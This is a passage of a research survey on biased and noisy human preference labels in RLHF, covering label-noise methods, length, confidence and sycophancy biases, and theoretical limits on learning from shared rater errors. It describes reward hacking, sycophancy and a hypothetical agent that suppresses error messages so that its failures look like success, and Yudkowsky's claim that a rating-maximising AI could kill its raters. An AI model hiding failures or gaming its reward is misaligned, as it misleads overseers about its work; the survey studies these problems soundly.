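Another approach is to discard labels that look wrong. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for responses with similar content and ignores the labels that fit worst. It uses Cleanlab's estimate to set the share of labels to ignore. When Pan and colleagues tested it by reversing labels in three datasets, mean squared error on unaltered test labels fell from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

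Filtering assumes that correct labels fit in with their neighbours better than incorrect ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if the errors follow a consistent pattern. A filter may also discard honest minority judgements and unusual cases where the obvious answer is wrong.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) keep all the labels but restrict what the reward model can learn from them. Their model builds each score from non-negative factors and pushes most towards zero, which leaves less room to fit accidental patterns. They trained it on 40,000 pairs with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. With 40% wrong, it scored up to 16.7% better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and about as well as one trained with 10–20% wrong. This approach assumes that a few factors are enough to explain most considered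 preferences.

### Using a small clean set

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted labels to estimate error rates that vary by response. It works with ratings of single responses as good or bad, and sets aside 5% of the training data as a clean set. A small network predicts two error rates for each remaining response: the chance that it is labelled "bad" if it is good, and the chance that it is labelled "good" if it is bad. The method uses these rates to estimate the true labels, then adjusts the rates until the pairs of responses and estimated labels resemble those in the clean set as closely as possible.

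The reward model then trains on a loss that corrects for the estimated error rates. If both rates are 0.2, the loss gives the recorded label a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label a weight of −0.33. Averaged over possible errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label.

The experiments used the same three datasets. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

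| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM, separate error rates | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate error rates helped considerably more than applying one rate to every response. It also helped in later policy training. On HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, a Qwen policy scored 0.794 for safety after training with CleanRM and 0.665 after training with an ordinary reward model.

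However, the team used a rule to generate errors that varied by response, which is the situation CleanRM is designed for. They also treated the datasets' original labels as clean, whereas real developers would have to get clean labels from experts or repeated judgements. If the experts shared a mistaken belief, the method would treat raters who disagreed with them as wrong. The team left pairwise comparisons to future work.

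## Errors that raters share

A shared error is a mistake that raters tend to make in the same direction, such as believing that reheating makes old rice safe. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors but not of shared ones.

Suppose every rater knows about the toxin, but 40% of labels are accidental errors. The correct answer then wins a majority of 11 labels with probability 75%, of 101 labels with probability 98%, and of 1,001 labels almost certainly. If instead nobody makes accidental errors but 60% of raters believe that reheating works, the wrong answer wins with those same probabilities. With 100 labels split 60 to 40, a 95% confidence interval for the wrong answer's lead in score runs from about 0 to 0.8. With 10,000 labels split the same way, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45, so the extra labels make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

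A reward model can also acquire a bias that its raters don't have, so experiments need to compare the model's scores with people's own judgements.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers are often more thorough, and lists are easy to scan, so raters in a hurry may treat either as a sign of quality. If the reward model then gives higher scores for length itself, the policy can raise its score by padding.

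In ordinary data, long answers differ from short ones in many ways besides length. To isolate single features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. The model then rewrote each result without the exaggeration, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

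The models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the padded version in 60.1%. However, people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of the list pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half. (Bharadwaj and colleagues call this disagreement "miscalibration", but it measures ranking errors.)

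All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of its comparisons, when only one response contained a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. If the responses were otherwise equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula would give lists a reward bonus of 0.64 based on the 65.5% figure, and training at β = 4 would multiply the odds of a list by 13. Real responses also differ in other ways, so some of the preference for lists may be a preference for better content.

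Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The reward model tended to favor features that people slightly disliked. The rewritten pairs may exaggerate this contrast, because jargon is more noticeable when little else differs between two answers.

### Confident wording

A confident answer sounds more competent, and a rater who can't check the facts has little else to judge by. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour stated confidence regardless of quality. They took pairs of better and worse responses from the RewardBench benchmark and added confidence scores. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3, so they carried no information about the answer.

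The table shows percentages calculated from their counts. Tulu-2-DPO is a policy trained by direct preference optimisation and serves as an implicit reward model. The last column shows the Llama-3 reward model after a correction.

| Test | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO | Llama-3 | Llama-3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better response, no confidence lines | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Picks high confidence, both copies of the better response | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
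| Picks high confidence, both copies of the worse response | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Picks the better response when it has low confidence and the worse one has high | 41% | 64% | 48% | 69% |

Adding a random number to the end of the text made ArmoRM score the worse response higher in most pairs. The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO.

Leng and colleagues corrected the Llama-3 reward model by training it further on pairs with random confidence scores. They trained it to score a preferred response higher when its stated confidence was high, and a rejected response higher when its stated confidence was low. A policy trained with the corrected model stated confidence that matched its accuracy more closely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its expected calibration error was 0.191, compared with 0.257 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 77% rather than 74%.

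Their other method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the answer, and adds

2 × (score − running average of scores) × (stated confidence − 0.5).

If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 3 gets 4.6 in total when the policy states 90% confidence, and 1.4 when it states 10%. This method reduced the calibration error on GSM8K further, to 0.155. But the formula uses an above-average score as evidence that an answer is right. If the warm, wrong rice answer scores above average, the policy gets a larger reward for stating it with more confidence. The method also depends on a separate confidence line that a program can remove, so it doesn't help when the whole answer is written in a confident tone.

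### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The correct answer is no, but a rater may prefer a response that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the misconception.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how raters' preference for agreement enters the reward. They cite an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, since that person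 is the most likely to hold any mistaken view in the prompt.

Take a prompt that expresses a mistaken view, and divide the reference policy's possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Draw one of each at random. For that pair, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average over all such pairs:

B = average of log[P(agreeing response preferred) / P(correcting response preferred)].

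If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model fits them exactly, the log-odds for each pair equal r(agreeing) − r(correcting). Averaging both sides gives

B = average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of correcting responses.

So the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when B is above zero.

It might seem enough to check whether raters choose the agreeing response in most pairs. This doesn't work, because a rare but heavy defeat can outweigh many narrow wins. In this invented example, all the correcting responses are equally good:

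| Agreeing responses | Share | Chance of beating a correction | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and mildly mistaken | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Plainly dangerous | 10% | 1% | −4.60 |
| Average | | 54% | −0.09 |

Raters choose the agreeing response 54% of the time, yet agreeing responses have a lower average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of 100%. The average reward determines whether light optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic. The effect of strong optimisation depends more on the highest rewards, which here go to the polite, mistaken responses.

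The result also needs some allowance for choices that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward for agreement is 0.07 lower on average than for correction. They prove that the reward must favour agreement if

B > ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the predicted choice rates for these pairs, and all true and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, B must exceed 0.22. Raters would produce that value by choosing agreement about 56% of the time in every pair.

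Raters could favour responses that agree with the user, whichever side of a debate the user is on. A reward model trained on their ratings would then learn to reward agreement with the user, even if the dataset were politically balanced.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user on factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

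Responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but where they favoured agreement, selecting more strongly for high scores made responses more sycophantic.

The instructions may have changed more than whether the response agreed with the user. A response written to support the user may also be more encouraging and hedge less, and the experiment didn't control for length or emotional tone. It also measured reward model scores rather than human labels. The results are good evidence that some reward models favour agreeing responses on many prompts, but they don't show how much of that preference came from raters.

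In a comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language-model judges chose the more sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 41% of the pairs. Their overall rate was still close to the human rate because they made errors in both directions, which mostly cancelled out.

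### The rater's passing state

Raters may also judge differently when they are tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain may prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The effects would tend to cancel if strain affected each rater in a different direction, but long shifts on disturbing material could bias many raters' choices the same way.

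Let f be the share of labels that raters give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes their probability of choosing the validating response. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) The overall rate of choosing that response changes by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted score difference rises from 0 to 0.12. At β = 4, that raises the odds of the validating response by about 60%.

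Averaging doesn't remove the shift, even if the raters never influence one another. Similar working conditions also tend to make labels from raters in the same group resemble each other. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the choice rate less certain but doesn't change its average shift of 3 points.

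All these numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measurements of the effect in preference labels. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. Developers could test the hypothesis by checking whether the same rater chooses validating responses more often after more exposure to such material. The hypothesis would look weaker if choices stayed stable over time after accounting for the topic, the model being rated and changes in the instructions.

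### Faults the rater cannot see

A rater can reason sensibly and still reward the wrong behaviour if part of it is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages. When the log contains nothing about a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

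Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. An empty log could mean either that the installation was skipped or that a failure was hidden. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at −0.6, so hiding the error looks 4.4 points better than showing it, although it is really 1 point worse. A rater who puts the chance at 90% values the empty log at −5.4, so hiding the error looks 0.4 points worse than showing it. Adding more raters doesn't correct the mistake if they see the same log and are equally trusting.

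Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation prints no message by default, a suspicious rater assumes that the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the two basic ways to go wrong. For any policy,

apparent utility = true utility + average overestimate − average underestimate.

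Suppose training finds a policy that looks better to the rater than the truly best policy but is actually worse. The rater's overestimate minus their underestimate must then be larger for this policy than for the best one. Either the rater overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the rater underestimates it less, which they call overjustification because the policy sacrifices true utility to make a better impression. Both can happen at once. The theorem assumes that each course of events always produces the same observation. It doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive.

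The proposed remedy is to model what the rater infers from each observation. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had found the wrong policy. This fixed three of them, though the team attributes one success to luck. In the fourth, successful installations looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the rater's choices couldn't show how much the difference mattered. The team simulated the rater with a formula, and they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. With real people, developers would have to find out what each rater assumes about what they didn't see.

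### Telling where a bias came from

A reward model's bias may come from its raters' real preferences, a coincidence in the data, or the pretrained language model it was built from. The remedy depends on the cause. If raters really prefer lists, for example, collecting more of their labels won't remove the bias, because the new labels will show the same preference.

Controlled pairs, in which two responses differ in little besides one feature, help identify biases that people share. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, people preferred lists in both the training examples and the controlled pairs, so the reward models' preference for lists probably came from the labels. Jargon was also slightly more common in the preferred training responses, but in the controlled pairs people tended to prefer responses with less of it, while the reward models still rewarded it. Perhaps jargon tended to accompany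 better answers in the training data, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon too.

Researchers can also plant a false pattern in the training data to test whether a reward model learns it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added two such patterns to a clean dataset. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response in bold type beat an identical one in plain type. In 1.4%, a response formatted as a list beat the same response without list formatting. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold type in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%, while an unbiased one would have been close to 50%. So few pairs can have a large effect because only formatting explains their labels. The experiment shows that reward models can pick up a bias this way, but not how often real biases arise from such patterns.

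Wu's reward models still preferred longer answers when half the labels were reversed at random, so the preference presumably came from the pretrained model or the training process.

Researchers can isolate the pretrained model's influence by training different base models on the same labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) first studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave the models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked every possible one-word answer by its score. Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models tended to favour words about love and relationships. The original language models differed in the same way before reward training.

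The team then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but models built on Qwen still differed from both. An existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities.

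This is strong evidence of inheritance, since identical labels can't explain the difference between the models. The evidence doesn't show which model is closer to what people value. Most of the tests used one-word answers, which are very different from what reward models usually score.

The origin of the confidence bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues note that existing training data generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so raters probably didn't teach the reward models directly to favour high scores. The models could have generalised from confident wording in preferred answers, or inherited the tendency. The paper's tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

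### What corrections need to know in advance

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every word, but to set that amount, developers have to know how much of the reward for length is undeserved. Suppose 100 extra words add useful detail worth 0.2 points on average, and the reward model gives 0.5 points for them. The penalty should then be 0.3 points per 100 words, because subtracting the full 0.5 would discourage useful detail.

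A length penalty can also change behaviour that developers weren't trying to change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama policy with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one. Compared with no penalty, the strong one cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty had left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Confidence probably rose partly because hedges make responses longer.

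Some methods instead estimate the effect of length from data. Lamparth and colleagues retested one that adjusts scores according to the overall relationship between length and reward. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, it cut the average size of their correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. Within individual prompts, however, the adjusted scores of the four strongest reward models tended to be higher for shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. The correlation within prompts is the one that matters, because the policy chooses between responses to the same prompt.

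A correction may also fail on unfamiliar text. When *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to a different dataset from the one used to fit it, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model and did not change significantly for another.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models by training them on new pairs in which the rejected response had been altered to have more of an unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but rose from 13% to 17% for lists and from 41% to 44% for sycophancy. Before this training, the models chose lists about as often as people did and sycophantic responses less often, so training them against these features moved them further from people's choices. Using the method therefore requires knowing which features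 a reward model overvalues, as well as which features sound undesirable.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with mistaken users. It subtracts a penalty λ from agreeing responses:

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(m_agree / m_correct).

Here m_agree is the average of e^(βr) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m_correct is the same average over its correcting responses. Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, β = 1, and m_agree is twice m_correct. Training without the penalty would double the odds of agreement and raise its probability to 46%. A penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, keeps it at 30%.

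This is the smallest change in that the resulting policy stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce. It doesn't make the policy less sycophantic than it was before training. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

To penalize a model for agreeing with users' false views, developers need to know which prompts contain one, or the penalty will also apply to agreement with users who are right. They also need a program that detects agreement reliably, including when a response only implies it. If the program misses some forms of agreement, training can push the policy towards those forms.

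Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it to select responses or train a policy, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. They prove that scores on a fixed benchmark can't show whether a correction removes a bias or moves it elsewhere, because the same corrected model can do either, depending on the reference policy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell which it did. Even the tests they recommend can only detect side effects on features developers think to measure.

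## Whether more feedback can correct a shared error

More feedback can correct a shared error if it comes from people who don't share the error or if it responds to a different question, but more labels of the same kind don't correct it.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose answer A says that reheating makes leftover rice safe, and answer B says to throw the rice away. A developer who knows nothing about food safety has to choose between them using only raters' comparisons, and 60% of raters choose A. The developer could be in either of two worlds:

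- A is better by g units of true utility, and most raters choose it because they are right.
- B is better by g units, and most raters choose A because they share a misconception.

The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so even a million of them wouldn't show which answer is better.

Any method that uses only the labels therefore chooses A with the same probability, s, in both worlds. Its expected regret is (1 − s)g if A is better and sg if B is better. These add up to g, so at least one is g/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of g/2 in both worlds, while following the majority gives a regret of zero in one and g in the other.

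This worst-case result doesn't mean that developers should ignore majorities. A developer who starts out 95% sure that the majority is right expects to lose only 0.05g by following it. But within these two worlds no number of labels can change that 95%, so it has to be based on something else, such as how often majorities were right on similar questions with known answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a general version for an agent whose observed reward in each situation may be corrupted. They pair each true reward function R, whose values lie between 0 and 1, with 1 − R. Suitable corruption makes both produce the same observed rewards. Over t steps, any policy's total true rewards under R and 1 − R add up to t, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is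 therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they allowed every kind of corruption, which leaves no connection between observed and true reward. But tightly limiting corruption may not be enough either. They construct environments where at most two situations have corrupted rewards, and an agent that knows this limit and tries to allow for it still does almost as badly as possible. With 100 situations at risk, it can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 in reward per step.

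### Why behaviour doesn't separate preferences from mistakes

The developer might hope to learn more by watching what raters do in the rest of their lives. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that an observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and many pairs produce the same behaviour:

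| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| R | Mostly sensibly, with some biases |
| The exact opposite, −R | Aims for whatever is worst by that standard, with the same biases |
| Exactly the actions they take | Perfectly rationally |
| Nothing at all | The same way whatever the reward |

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Turning R into −R and reversing the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's wants from their opposite. The last two pairs in the table are close to the simplest possible, because they don't require a separate account of the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible description is more complex than these,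 but they offer this as a conjecture. (All these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair look simple.)

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, contrasts this with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. It does matter with preferences, because an AI that tries to satisfy R will do the opposite of one that tries to satisfy −R.

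People can recognise each other's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. Asking a rater "Was that a mistake?" doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer is more behaviour to interpret. It helps only if we assume that people's reports about their mistakes are usually true.

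Such assumptions can be modest. Assuming that people would rather not be poisoned rules out −R for the rice question, and facts about bacteria then determine which answer is better. The theorem rules out inferring preferences with no assumptions, but it doesn't show that weak, widely accepted ones are insufficient. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set will be enough.

### Yudkowsky's claim about systematic errors

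Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger, informal claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the model that best predicts their ratings will include those errors. He says an AI that perfectly maximised the ratings would kill the raters.

The claim about prediction is well supported, since a perfectly calibrated reward model reproduces its raters' mistakes. The claim about killing also requires that some disastrous outcomes would receive very high ratings and that the AI is powerful enough to bring them about. The essay argues for both premises but doesn't test them.

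In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about this passage, one participant asks why a slightly wrong reward model would be catastrophic, when it might just lose some value where it is wrong. The other replies that a slight error everywhere would be fine, but the danger is that ratings are wildly wrong about some kinds of outcome.

The first participant then suggests that a trillion examples of happy situations might specify every aspect of happiness that matters. More examples would help with situations the data had left out, but not with examples that people rate wrongly. The dialogue mentions a day at a theme park where queues took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. If most visitors remember such days this way, collecting ratings from more visitors afterwards would repeat the error.

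Because the errors are regular, they could also be easier to correct, since a developer who knows the pattern can subtract it. But the developer has to know that the pattern is an error, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a pattern's simplicity and predictability don't show whether it is a bias or a preference.

### Gaikwad's theorem

Gaikwad tries to calculate how much feedback a learner needs when raters are biased on some prompts. Suppose that on these prompts either confident answers or cautious ones are better, and the learner has to find out which. The theorem uses three quantities:

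- α is the share of prompts on which feedback is biased.
- ε is the strength of the bias. On affected prompts, raters choose the confident answer at a rate of ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other.
- γ is the stake, the true utility lost by acting as if in the wrong world.

Each label on an affected prompt provides a little evidence about which world is real. The KL divergence between the two choice rates measures how much:

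κ = 2ε log[(1 + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)], or about 8ε² when ε is small.

If the learner sees n prompts, about nα of them are affected, so the total evidence is at most nακ. A standard inequality then implies that the learner picks the wrong world with a probability of at least ¼ exp(−nακ), averaged over the two worlds. Multiplying by the stake gives

worst-case loss ≥ (γ/4) exp(−nακ).

This bound holds only if γ is an average over all prompts. If a wrong choice reduces utility by γ on each affected prompt and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss is at most αγ, so the bound must also be multiplied by α.

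With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, κ is about 0.081 and the bound falls quickly:

| Prompts seen (n) | Loss is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25γ |
| 1,000 | 0.11γ |
| 4,000 | 0.01γ |
| 10,000 | 0.0001γ |

In the abstract of the paper's third version, Gaikwad writes that a learner needs "exponentially many samples exp(n*alpha*epsilon^2)". That can't be the number required, because n is itself the number of samples. The exponential describes how fast the bound shrinks. The theorem implies that the learner needs on the order of 1/(αε²) samples, which is 10,000 here, times a logarithmic factor that depends on how small a loss the developer will accept.

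A lower bound doesn't guarantee that this many samples is enough, but a crude counting method shows that the number needn't be exponential. If raters split evenly on all unaffected prompts, they choose the confident answer 50.1% of the time overall in one world and 49.9% in the other. Counting those choices across 2.3 million labels would identify the right world with at least 99% probability, even if the learner didn't know which prompts were affected.

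Gaikwad proposes an oracle that flags the prompts where feedback is biased. The learner could then reach 99% with about 230 labels on flagged prompts, though finding that many would mean searching about 23,000 prompts. If the flag caught only half the affected prompts, the search would take twice as long. The flag does save labels, but there is no exponential barrier for it to overcome. The lower bound applies even to learners that have the flag, since its proof doesn't assume that the affected prompts are unknown.

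The flag also works only because the labels in Gaikwad's two worlds differ and the learner knows which choice rate belongs to which world. In the rice example, raters choose A 60% of the time in both worlds, so the evidence per label, κ, is zero and the bound stays at γ/4 however large n becomes. A developer who saw a flag on the rice question would learn that raters are unreliable there, but not whether the 60% are right. If the developer also knew that most raters were wrong, they could choose the minority's answer.

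This direction is wrong in one version of the paper. Raters there choose the better answer at a rate of ½ − ε in both worlds, so most of them are wrong. Yet according to the proof sketch, repeated comparisons on flagged prompts reveal which answer is better. Following the majority would instead select the worse answer, and more reliably with more labels.

Gaikwad suggests several ways to build a flag. One is to train two reward models on separate data and flag the prompts where they disagree. This would miss an error that all raters share, because both models would learn it. Another is to flag the kinds of prompt where a reward model does badly on an audited set of comparisons. This works only if the auditors don't share the error.

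### Information from outside the labels

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it can check each situation from a source known to be sound. Without one, it needs more than 2q sources for each situation, of which at most q are ever wrong. A majority vote among them must then be right, so three sources are enough if no more than one is unreliable. A thousand raters who all learned the same kitchen folklore don't meet this condition, because most of the sources are wrong together. (Everitt and colleagues caution that people's mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions from the ones they use for faulty sensors.)

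Asking the same raters an additional question can sometimes correct an error that most of them share. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of raters think reheated rice is safe and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 40% know it can contain a toxin but expect 70% of people to think it is safe. The average prediction is that 82% will say "safe". Only 60% do, so "unsafe" is the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning that more people chose it than predicted. MIT News reported that choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority votes on questions about topics including state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices.

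The method depends on some people knowing the right answer and realising that many others don't. The method can't help if nobody has heard of the toxin. It might also be harder to apply to a choice between two poems than to a question of fact.

Knowing the structure of a bias can help developers correct for it. If raters favour whichever side the user takes, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, developers can show them the same question twice, with the user leaning towards "yes" once and "no" once. Suppose 70% of raters choose the "yes" answer in the first case and 40% in the second, or log-odds of 0.85 and −0.41. The average, 0.22, is the raters' preference without the user's influence, or about 55% choosing "yes". Half the difference, 0.63, is the bonus raters give an answer for agreeing with the user.

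This calculation assumes that the bonus is equally large in both directions and that the user's opinion doesn't affect which answer is better. It removes only the bias the developer modelled. If raters believe a myth regardless of what the user says, their belief still affects the 0.22.

Unlike human raters, a program that verifies mathematical answers isn't swayed by confident prose. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses both 16,038 preference labels from a large crowd and correctness labels on many responses sampled from a language model. The paper describes the crowd's labels as an unbiased estimate of human preference. They may well be, but they could still be a biased measure of which answer is correct.

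Developers could measure how much raters overvalue confidence on checkable questions and subtract that amount from their ratings of answers to other questions. This assumes that the bias is equally large on questions raters can't check, which is doubtful because raters may rely on a confident tone most when they have no other way to judge.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends addressing fluent but wrong answers by fact-checking, using expert labels and grounding answers in retrieved documents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from comparisons that people and language models curated together, reports that non-experts can't easily judge some pairs of answers. It also reports that language models were more reliable than its human annotators for mathematics and code.

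The combined curation agreed with the original human labels on 87% of comparisons with uncontroversial labels and 77% of those with potentially controversial labels. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a curator who corrected a human error would lower the agreement. Expert review relies on the experts knowing the answer and not sharing a misconception of their own. On matters of taste, developers must also decide whether experts' preferences should count for more.

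Developers can have trusted reviewers judge some of the comparisons again, as they must to build CleanRM's small clean set. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time whichever answer is better, one judgement turns even odds into odds of 9 to 1 that the preferred answer is better. Three such reviewers who agree give odds of 729 to 1 if their mistakes are independent.

The sample must also include the prompts where raters go wrong. If an error affects 1% of prompts, a random sample of 300 contains three of them on average, and has a 5% chance of containing none. Developers who already suspect errors on food safety can sample those prompts heavily, but a random audit may miss an error that nobody suspects.

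The majority's verdict can depend heavily on which raters are included. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed the most inconsistent raters from its data, the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, since a person can be consistently mistaken.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Trusted labels are expensive, so developers may combine a few of them with many cheap labels from an AI judge. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. One of their methods modifies the loss for direct preference optimisation:

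corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on the human-labelled pairs.

The same idea works for a simple rate. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The judge's bias is 15 points, and subtracting it from 70% gives a corrected rate of 55%. Pooling the human and AI labels would give 69.9%, because there are a hundred times as many AI labels.

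Whether this improves on using the human labels alone depends on how often the judge and people agree. The standard error from 1,000 human labels is 1.6 points. If the judge disagrees with people on 15% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points. If they disagree on 35%, it rises to 1.8, and the AI labels have made this particular estimate worse. (They could still be useful for training, where they cover many more prompts.)

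The two sets of pairs may also contain different kinds of response, so Xia and colleagues give more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. This works only if the human data include every kind of response in the AI data. If people never judged long technical answers, no weighting can reveal the judge's bias on them. Errors in the weights do more damage when the judge's labels differ from human labels more often.

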